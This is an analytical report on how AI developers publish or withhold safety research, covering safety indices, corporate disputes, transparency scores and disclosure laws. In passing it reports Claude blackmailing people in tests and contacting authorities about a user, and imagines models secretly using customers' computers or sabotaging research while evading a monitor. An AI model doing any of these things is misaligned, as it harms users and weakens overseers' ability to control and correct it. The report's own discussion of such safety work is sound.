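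| Meta | None found | None found | Pre-release versions of Muse Spark for outside evaluators |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Open weights, plus versions saved during training |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found | Open weights |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |

The MATS programme pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. The Alignment Project is an international research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's evidence for Google DeepMind's fund is a listing on another organisation's website, so the amount is less certain than that of OpenAI's contribution, which OpenAI announced itself.

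Two of the top three developers offer most outside researchers $1,000 in credits, which pay for queries to a model but don't let anyone inspect its internals. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral release models with open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can inspect those models' internals, retrain them and publish the results without asking permission. Researchers can also use the versions DeepSeek saved during training to study how a model's behaviour develops.

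Three of these four companies have no papers in the institute's count, and Alibaba Cloud has four. Their open models may still have made a good deal of safety research by others possible. The value of access to their weights depends partly on how closely the models resemble the most capable closed ones. Access also creates a risk, because an attacker can retrain the weights to remove the models' safeguards.

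### Why Meta and Mistral both got an F

Meta published nine papers and Mistral none, but both received an F for Existential Safety. Published research is only one of four indicators in that domain, along with the company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers.

The institute's written grading scale puts most weight on strategy. An F means a company has "no credible strategy", lacks safeguards or increases the risk of catastrophe. The institute found no existential safety strategy at either company. Meta had added loss of control to the risks in its safety framework, and reviewers welcomed its new interest in the subject. But Meta had also removed a commitment to stop developing a model that reached the framework's critical threshold, and now plans to continue development with safeguards in place.

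Meta could have scored well above Mistral even though both received an F. The institute's overall scores suggest that it rounds grades down, in which case an F covers any average below 0.7.

The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their research records and support for outsiders, as it found no explicit safety strategy at these three either. But more papers did not guarantee a better grade. Google DeepMind got a D with 40 papers, while OpenAI got a D+ with 28.

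## Why do developers withhold safety research?

Publication counts leave out research that developers keep private. Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said that some research stays inside their companies. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS programme, collects several of these accounts along with possible explanations. The explanations include protecting the public and protecting only the company, and outsiders often can't tell which one applies to a particular paper.

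### The reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason is competition. A safety method can also make a model more useful, as training on human feedback did, and a developer that publishes one gives rivals the benefit of research it paid for. Developers can also argue that withholding research serves the public. If the most careful developer publishes an improvement that speeds up everyone's work, it may lose its lead to a less careful one and leave the whole industry less time to solve safety problems.

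Attackers can use the details of a successful test. If researchers find a prompt that gets a widely used model to give dangerous help and publish it before the developer fixes the fault, anyone can use it. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

Some researchers worry that even general papers about misbehaving AI could do harm, because later models will train on them and may learn to behave as described. The researcher Alex Turner calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment" and suggests filtering such text out of the training data. He doesn't think AI pessimists should stop publishing, since their papers are a tiny fraction of that data.

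Findings can also embarrass a company or become evidence in court. A developer that looks hard for faults has more of them on record to explain than a competitor that never looked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had blackmailed people in tests and could contact the authorities about a user's wrongdoing. One reader of the essay complained that the press vilified Claude and so punished the only company openly publishing such research. Early results may turn out to be wrong, and a false alarm could lead people to ignore the next warning.

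AI developers face real legal risk. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harms. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) notes that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades.

The last reason is that writing a good paper and getting it through review can take researchers' time away from making the next model safer. Much safety work also consists of small engineering improvements to already public methods, and researchers may not think these improvements deserve a paper. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but often weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort.

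### The reasons to publish

Outsiders can correct a developer's mistakes only if they can see the work. When SecureBio reran its virology test, for example, it found a difference between two OpenAI models that OpenAI's own version of the test had not shown.

A safety method also protects more people if more developers use it. If one company can detect deception in its models but its competitors can't, people are still exposed to deception by the competitors' models. Sharing the method also saves other companies the cost of rediscovering it.

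Publishing benefits developers too. Many researchers want public credit for their work and may prefer an employer that lets them publish. Useful papers build a company's reputation among customers and officials. Publishing can also shape the rules, because regulators are more likely to require a practice they know about and that someone has shown to work. Researchers mostly from Google proposed model cards, for instance, and other developers now publish them.

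### A decision rule

A developer can combine these reasons by estimating the net value of publishing:

net value = (C + U + R) − (K + A + L + T)

- C is the value of outside correction.
- U is the value of wider use of the method.
- R is the gain in recruitment, reputation and influence on rules.
- K is the cost of helping competitors.
- A is the cost of helping attackers.
- L is the cost of embarrassment and legal liability.
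- T is the cost of staff time.

If the result is positive, the developer should publish. But a company and the public would put different numbers into the formula. This table uses invented values for a tool that detects deception in a model and a training method that makes models both safer and more capable.

| | Detector: company | Detector: everyone | Training method: company | Training method: everyone |
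|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside correction (C) | +2 | +4 | +1 | +2 |
| Wider use (U) | +1 | +8 | +1 | +5 |
| Recruitment, reputation, influence (R) | +3 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Helping competitors (K) | −2 | 0 | −9 | −6 |
| Helping attackers (A) | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Embarrassment, liability (L) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff time (T) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Net value** | **+1** | **+8** | **−7** | **−2** |

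Some entries in the "everyone" columns are zero because one party's gain is another's loss. When one company recruits a researcher, the others can't, and when a company pays damages, someone else receives them. But helping competitors with the training method harms everyone in this example, because faster AI development leaves less time for safety work.

Publishing the detector has a net value of +1 to the company, so it should publish. If its lawyers raised their estimate of the harm from embarrassment and liability from 1 to 3, that value would fall to −1 and the company would keep the detector secret, even though publication would still be worth +8 to everyone.

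Fully publishing the training method benefits neither the company nor the public, but the public's result depends on a disputed estimate of the harm from faster development. Someone who puts that harm at only 3 points would get +1 for the public and want the method published, while the company would still be at −7. A company that withholds such a method and cites safety may be right, but it would have made the same choice for commercial reasons alone.

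A company could also publish its test results and keep the training recipe secret. Suppose it then gained 1 for correction and 2 for reputation, and lost 1 for helping competitors and 1 for staff time. The public might gain 1 for correction and 2 for wider use, with the same two losses. Each would net +1, so partial release would be better than full publication or silence.

The formula leaves out the fact that a developer can publish a withheld paper later but can't undo publication. This favours waiting when nobody knows how much the paper would help attackers. Waiting also has a downside, because competitors keep releasing models without the paper's safety method.

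### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google used to publish freely. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which relays a Washington Post report, reports that Jeff Dean's AI department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, after ChatGPT launched, Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company.

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules further. The newspaper cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI and required several approvals before researchers could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely.

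In the most serious allegation, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. It did not address the allegation about unflattering papers in that reply.

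The decisions probably had different motives. An embargo on a valuable technique protects Google from competitors, and holding back an unflattering comparison avoids damage to its reputation. The reason for withholding criticism of OpenAI is less clear. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to keep attackers from learning about the weaknesses.

A six-month delay matters little for a general theory, but a finding about a particular model's faults may be out of date by then because the developer may have replaced the model.

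The embargo did not obviously reduce DeepMind's published work on extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's count of this work fell only slightly in 2025, and the pace picked up in early 2026. But the count can't show which papers are missing, and the embargo covered generative AI research of all kinds.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and his researchers thought the rules might have made the company less attractive to research-minded staff.

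This is weak evidence that secrecy drove people away. Nolan asked five current and former employees about the recent departures, and they mentioned cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of those who had left in the previous year, 14% went to OpenAI, which is not known for publishing its methods. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. The publication rules were probably part of that change.

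### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what his team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a WIRED report. WIRED's sources said at least one other team member had left. The accusation is that OpenAI held back work on the economic harm AI might do.

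OpenAI describes its economic research very differently in *The AI jobs transition framework*. The company says its role is to identify where the economy is already changing and to "disseminate this data widely". It warns against overstating immediate disruption as well as understating the long-run effects. A company that holds this view could reject an alarming paper because it thinks the evidence is too thin.

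OpenAI could also use the same standard as an excuse. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI policy researcher who said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. That supports Cunningham's complaint, though the source is anonymous. It is also strange to require a solution from an economist who is measuring job losses. But outsiders can't read the withheld work, so they can't judge whether OpenAI suppressed sound findings or rejected weak ones.

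### Meta's child-safety research

The public record is much fuller for Meta, though the dispute is about its social media and virtual-reality products, not its AI models. In September 2025, six current and former researchers alleged that Meta had used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research, as The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports. They said the practice began after Congress scrutinised the company in 2021.

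Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, told senators his team found that underage users of Meta's headsets in Germany faced demands for sex acts and nude photos. "Meta demanded that we erase any evidence," he said, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025). His former colleague Savage addressed Meta's denials one by one in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025).

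| Allegation | Meta's reply | Savage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers rejected studies and edited results | Lawyers give advice and never edit results, and research leaders decide what to study | She and her colleagues repeatedly saw lawyers approve, reject and edit studies |
| Meta had evidence from Germany deleted | Privacy law requires deletion of data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent | The team was interviewing the child's mother, who had consented |
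| Meta obstructed research on children | It had no blanket ban, and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022 | Approval doesn't mean a study took place, and even the number of completed studies is a poor measure of commitment to safety |

Meta did not confirm or dispute the events in Germany. It said its new review process was meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions. Savage says Meta's lawyers told her the purpose of the process was to "mitigate risk" to the company.

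Approved studies are not always carried out, so counting them settles little. For example, Meta approved Project Horton, a study Savage had proposed of how to establish users' ages, but never carried it out. Meta said it dropped the study because it was already developing parental controls and a tool asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage disputed this reason, saying that the parental controls were released before the project was approved and that children can easily give a false date.

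In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and their effects on children's mental health. The penalty was $375 million, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and its lawyers argued that it does disclose risks.

The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that the jury relied heavily on internal documents. According to one, a 2019 presentation, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Both companies said they would appeal.

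Meta's lawyers called some of the research outdated, misleading and out of context. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company shouldn't release its user research, because a famous leak had shown him how others would misrepresent it. A survey finding that users say an app makes them feel worse doesn't prove that the app harmed them, but Meta could explain this in a published paper that includes the full data.

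For AI developers, these verdicts weaken the legal argument for secrecy. Meta kept its research internal, and jurors saw it anyway. The New Mexico jury also treated concealment as part of the offence. A company could avoid creating damaging evidence only by not doing the research, which is worse for its users than doing it in private. *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026), an Indonesian news report, quotes Kate Blocker of Children and Screens, who fears that companies may now regard continued research as a liability.

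### The argument about safety hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial gain. The author is confident that leading developers keep some safety research private, but much less sure why. Lack of time and the small size of many improvements probably explain most of the withholding.

The essay nevertheless describes several incentives to withhold safety research. If only one developer knows how to make a model reliable, it can sell that reliability to business customers. It can also comply sooner than its competitors if the law becomes stricter. A developer may also hide a method it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would invite people to ask why the developer doesn't use it.

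The self-driving car industry offers a precedent. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made companies reluctant to share crash data. The comparison has limits, because self-driving car companies have to demonstrate safety before they can put cars on the road, while AI developers can usually release a model without passing such a test. Safety knowledge therefore helps a self-driving car company get to market in a way that it usually doesn't help an AI developer.

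Current and former OpenAI employees have given different accounts of how freely the company publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was writing mainly about practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure.

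A reader reasonably objected to the idea that customers would pay extra for safety that only one supplier offers. Customers care whether a model leaks their data or ruins their code, but a catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever supplier they had chosen. They therefore have little reason to pay one supplier more for a lower risk of catastrophe, and the supplier gains little by withholding research on it. The author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap, because a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for unauthorised tasks costs that customer money and is also a warning sign of larger dangers.

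The objection narrows the theory but doesn't refute it. Developers should be most tempted to withhold methods that also make a product more reliable. Another reader noted that companies do a lot of safety research on scalable oversight, which is also useful for capabilities, so they would probably rather not publish it.

The essay also considers two possible benefits of hoarding. Each company would have to build its own safety team and might understand its methods better as a result. A visible but minor failure at a careless company could increase pressure for regulation. These benefits seem small compared with the harm of leaving known faults in models that millions of people use, and the essay still favours more openness.

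### Between publication and secrecy

Developers have several options between full publication and silence, and the best one depends on which cost they are trying to avoid.

| Option | What it can protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A temporary commercial lead, or time to fix a fault | Others go without the research in the meantime |
| Partial release | Training recipes, attack details | Outsiders may be unable to repeat the work |
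| Sharing among developers | Details that would help attackers | Academics and the public see nothing |
| Disclosure to a government institute | Security-sensitive and commercial details | The public has to trust the institute |
| Redacted report with outside review | Individual sensitive passages | The public has to trust the reviewers |

A publication delay works best if the developer sets an end date and ties it to a reason. If researchers find a way around a model's safeguards, for example, they could publish once the developer has fixed the fault. A standard six-month embargo is simpler to run but may be too long for some papers and too short for others.

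Developers already share some information with one another. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. As publicly described, the agreement doesn't appear to cover ways of making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* asked how many staff the forum had, what its budget was and whom it answered to. The author conceded that the essay had recommended supporting the forum without enough independent evidence that it worked.

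A government institute can examine material that a company won't show its competitors, but the public may not learn that it has done so. When British lawmakers complained about the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). Companies could at least name the institute and state what it tested without revealing the results.

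Outside auditors could also inspect a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. The essay suggests they certify companies that share enough of it. This would address the main problem with the disputes at DeepMind and OpenAI, which is that no independent party has compared the withheld papers with the published ones.

### Anthropic's redacted risk reports

Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework that took effect in February 2026, the company publishes its risk reports with some passages removed. In certain circumstances, it must also appoint outside experts without major conflicts of interest to read an unredacted or minimally redacted copy and publish a review of the company's reasoning.

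Suppose Anthropic argues in a report that a model is unlikely to sabotage the company's research because a monitoring system would catch it. A full description of the monitor could help someone evade it, so Anthropic could remove that description but still publish the claim, the monitor's error rate and the conclusion. Readers would know how much the argument depends on the monitor, but they couldn't check how the monitor works. A reviewer with the full text could check that and tell the public whether the missing passage supports the conclusion.

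This arrangement works well for keeping sensitive information from attackers and competitors. It does less to prevent Anthropic from removing passages that are merely embarrassing, because the company decides what to redact. Trade-secret exemptions in law create a similar temptation. A reviewer can expose a redaction made to avoid embarrassment only by seeing the passage, so the check depends heavily on how much is removed from a "minimally" redacted report. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, and it doesn't have to commission a review of every report.

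Anthropic could make its redactions easier to judge by marking each one with a reason, such as security, privacy or commercial confidentiality. The reviewers could then say whether they agreed with each reason. If they found that a passage labelled "security" contained nothing an attacker could use, readers would have grounds to distrust the other redactions.

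## Why do some developers disclose more than others?

In 2025 IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI says such differences come mainly from how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than from incentives that affect the whole industry. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything the index covers, but not why IBM chose to and xAI didn't.

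Grouping the thirteen companies by shared traits may suggest why some disclose more than others. This table shows each group's average score and the gap between groups recalculated without IBM.

| Comparison (number of companies) | First group | Second group | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses (4) or not (9) | 68.0 | 28.6 | +39.4 | +30.4 |
| Wrote its own report for the index (7) or not (6) | 54.1 | 25.0 | +29.1 | +22.3 |
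| Open weights (5) or closed (8) | 50.0 | 34.9 | +15.1 | +3.9 |
| Signed at least part of the EU code of practice (8) or not (5) | 45.0 | 33.8 | +11.2 | +4.1 |
| Based in the United States (9) or elsewhere (4) | 43.0 | 35.5 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Established technology firm (6) or startup (7) | 41.0 | 40.4 | +0.6 | −10.2 |
| Frontier Model Forum member (5) or not (8) | 38.4 | 42.1 | −3.7 | +3.8 |

The averages use the companies' final scores. Some of Wan and colleagues' group figures don't match those scores. For example, they report that established firms lead startups by about 11 points, but the two groups are level on the final scores.

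With so few companies, removing one can change the result. Without IBM, most of the advantage of open weights disappears, and so does nearly all of the American lead. Only the first two gaps stay large, and they are hard to separate because all four companies that sell mainly to businesses also wrote their own reports.

### Selling to businesses

Wan and colleagues classify companies by what they offer. AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer sell businesses access to their models but have no consumer app for those models. Meta and Midjourney have only an app, and the other seven companies have both. The first four companies disclose far more about data and computing power than the other nine.

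| Share of points earned | Business sellers | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 67% | 15% |
| Properties of the data, such as size and languages | 35% | 7% |
| Computing power and environmental impact | 58% | 11% |

Some developers may disclose more because of who their customers are. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know where the training data came from. Someone choosing a chatbot can do little with that information. IBM advertises its Granite models as trustworthy and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data.

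The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because only three of the 715 ways to pick four companies from thirteen give an average of 68 or more. But the customer explanation has other problems.

Amazon doesn't fit this pattern. On the 26 indicators in the table above, IBM earned 26 points, Writer 18 and AI21 Labs 13, but Amazon earned 3, about the same as the average company that doesn't sell mainly to businesses. One company that declined to take part even told the Stanford team that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers.

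The choice of companies also favours business sellers. The team wrote the reports for six companies that didn't file their own, and none of the six sells mainly to businesses. Any business seller that refused to file was therefore left out of the index, while xAI and Mistral stayed in with low scores. Comparing only companies that filed reduces this problem. Business sellers still lead by 68 to 36, but the other group is just Google, Meta and OpenAI.

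The pattern was also reversed in 2023. Among the six companies that the index has scored every year, Amazon and AI21 Labs scored lowest, averaging 18.5, while the other four averaged 44.5. By 2025, the two business sellers averaged 52.5 and the other four 38.3. If the two already sold mainly to businesses in 2023, having business customers was not enough to make them open. It may only have made them more willing to disclose once they were asked to do so for the index.

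### Frontier Model Forum members

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Microsoft, the sixth member, declined to take part. The other five members' transparency scores ranged from 31 to 46, while non-members took the top three places and the bottom four. Wan and colleagues suggest that members want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to stand out as highly transparent. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

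The suggestion fits some members better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and because their total scores differ, they could have matched on at most 89. Amazon and Google matched on 82. Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70, but matched two non-members, Alibaba and xAI, on 75 each.

Such matches need careful reading, because two companies that disclose very little will agree on most indicators. Midjourney and xAI matched on 88.

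Forum members are less open about how they build models than about safety. They averaged 3.8 of the 26 points for data and computing power, compared with 8.6 for non-members. On the ten indicators for risks and mitigations, they averaged 4.6, compared with 2.8 for non-members. Wan and colleagues think large companies guard their methods more closely but can afford staff to write policies. Google cited its role as a founding member when it declined to say how much computing power it had used. It said that it endorsed the forum's methodology, but that specific numbers could reveal trade secrets.

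The four members graded in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index took the top four places in July 2026. Membership can't be the whole explanation there either, since Meta was already a member when it came sixth in December 2025.

### Chinese and American developers

Chinese developers give their government information that the public may never see. As the Future of Life Institute explains, Chinese rules require companies to file details of their algorithms, carry out security assessments before deployment and keep records of where their training data came from. The national standard for carrying out these assessments is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have met their legal duties. Penalties for breaking the binding rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and removal from app stores.

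A Chinese regulator may therefore know a lot about how DeepSeek trained its model, but the company gets no points for this in an index of public information. The institute thinks this system may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments.

But the system doesn't stop a company from publishing. DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for computing power, more than any member of the Frontier Model Forum. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, though all three operate under the same national laws. Alibaba matched DeepSeek on 88 transparency indicators, but it also matched xAI, an American company, on 84.

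Part of the regional gap may come from the measurement. The whole Stanford team works in the United States, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some indicators may assume Western ways of holding companies to account. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek documents to reduce the risk of missing any.

Scores also vary widely among companies outside the United States. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, scored 66, while Mistral, the only company from the European Union, scored 18.

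### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can learn its size and much of its design, so an open-weight developer can keep less of this information secret. The five open developers earned 16 of 20 possible points on the four indicators for basic model information, while the eight closed developers earned 4 of 32.

Users can't tell from the weights which data the developer used, what risks it tested for or how well its safeguards work. Of the five open developers, only IBM also released code that lets others train and run the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned three of their 30 possible points for risks and mitigations. Their average total score was 29.7, below the average for closed developers. Writer, which didn't release its weights, scored 72.

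The first edition had the same problem. Fortune (2023) reported that Hugging Face, assessed on its open model BLOOMZ, came second with 53 points but scored 0% on risk.

### Size, founding purpose and leadership

Established firms and startups had almost the same average score, and both groups had a median of 35. These categories are a poor measure of size, though. OpenAI counts as a startup, while xAI counts as established because it includes the social network X.

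The scale of the model may matter more, since the developers thought to use the most computing power are more secretive about how much they use. A company like IBM, whose model cost $10 million, may also give away less by publishing its methods than a company that has spent far more to get ahead of its competitors.

A company's founding purpose seems to affect what it discloses more than how much. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Each earned seven of the ten points for risks and mitigations, behind only IBM. But neither earned more than three of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, perhaps because a company can be sincere about safety and still treat its training methods as a trade secret.

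A developer doesn't necessarily disclose more because its leader worries about AI. Elon Musk supported an earlier California safety bill, yet xAI earned none of the ten points, and the institute's reviewers noted a gap between his statements and the company's conduct.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026, having published a more detailed safety framework and done more testing. A change of leaders, which reviewers welcomed, may have helped. But legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and four other companies also updated their frameworks, so the new leaders may not fully explain Meta's rise.

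xAI went the other way, from fourth to seventh. Its failure to answer the survey was only part of the reason. Reviewers also gave it an F for Current Harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images, including of minors. In December, Cumming had already listed both Meta and xAI among the "stragglers", well behind the top three.

### Why Meta fell and AI21 Labs rose

The Transparency Index has scored six companies in all three editions.

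| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |

AI21 Labs' 2024 score is a range because Wan and colleagues say only that it fell by less than ten points in 2025.

Meta ranked first of the six developers in 2023 and OpenAI second, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last. After 2024, Meta lost points in every part of the index: 8 for the resources used to build the model, 13 for the model itself and 8 for its use. Its technical report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of content the model should avoid, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no such list for Llama 4, and no longer described the stages of training or the instructions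 it gave to people creating data.

OpenAI's decline was smaller and came entirely after 2024. Wan and colleagues link such declines to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market.

Commercial pressure affects every developer, however, and some became much more open. In 2024 Meta scored 60 and IBM scored 64. A year later they were 64 points apart, although both are large American companies whose flagship models then had open weights. IBM's focus on business customers may have contributed, but it can't easily explain why the gap opened that year. Decisions inside the two companies are a more likely cause, though the scores don't show who made them or why.

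AI21 Labs made most of its gains in 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports. About half of its points that year came from information it had not published before.

### Do ratings change what developers publish?

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, said he hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to improve.

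The 2024 edition provides the best evidence of an effect. In 2023 the team scored only the public information it could find. In 2024 it asked companies for reports and published them. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

Some of this information was easy to give. Several companies just clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. But several others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

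The index may also have prompted disclosures about security. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say the index led to some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect.

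Cooperation then fell. Wan and colleagues report that 14 of the 19 companies contacted in 2024 filed, but only 7 of 23 did in 2025. Contacting more companies partly explains the lower share, but all seven had filed before, so half of the earlier participants dropped out and no new ones joined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

Participation in the AI Safety Index has been steadier. Five of eight companies answered its survey in December 2025, and five of nine did in July 2026.

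A rating has a lasting effect if a company publishes the same facts about its next model without being asked. AI21 Labs instead disclosed less. In 2024 it said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, but for its next model it gave only a rough total of 1,500 chips and an approximate split between the two suppliers. It also stopped disclosing its energy use and carbon emissions.

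Anthropic may be the best example of lasting improvement. Its score rose from 36 in 2023 to 46 in 2025, even though many criteria had become stricter. The Stanford team compiled Anthropic's information from public sources in both years. This is weak evidence that the index caused the change, because the questions were different and Anthropic corrected its draft scores in 2025.

IBM clearly wrote its answers with the score in mind, since almost all of them follow the format of the sample answers the team provided. The information is still useful, because outsiders can learn the same thing from a breakdown of a model's costs whatever IBM's motive was. To find out whether such openness lasts, the team could pick a later IBM model without warning and score only what the company had already published about it.

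## What does the law now require developers to publish?

Developers can stop answering a rating's questions, as half of the transparency index's earlier participants did in 2025, but they have less choice about what the law requires. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on disclosure by frontier developers. The Californian and EU rules already apply, and the New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027. The three states require developers to publish fairly short documents. The EU requires much fuller ones, but most go only to a regulator. None of the four laws requires developers to publish their research.

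### The four laws in December 2026

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended and now closely follows SB 53. Illinois used much of the same wording in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026.

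In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The EU column below describes a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
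| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in the state | Over 10²⁶ training operations | The most advanced, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public documents | Framework; report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents only when needed to reduce risk |
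| For regulators only | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally quarterly; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework, model report and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | None in the framework sent to the regulator |
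| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No compliance audit, but outside evaluators get access to the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives California's start date, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the European dates. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the European incident deadlines. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European fines.

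The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the European rules but none of the state laws. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

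The state laws impose most of their duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework or risk assessment. They must report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but in all three states only large developers face civil penalties for violating these duties.

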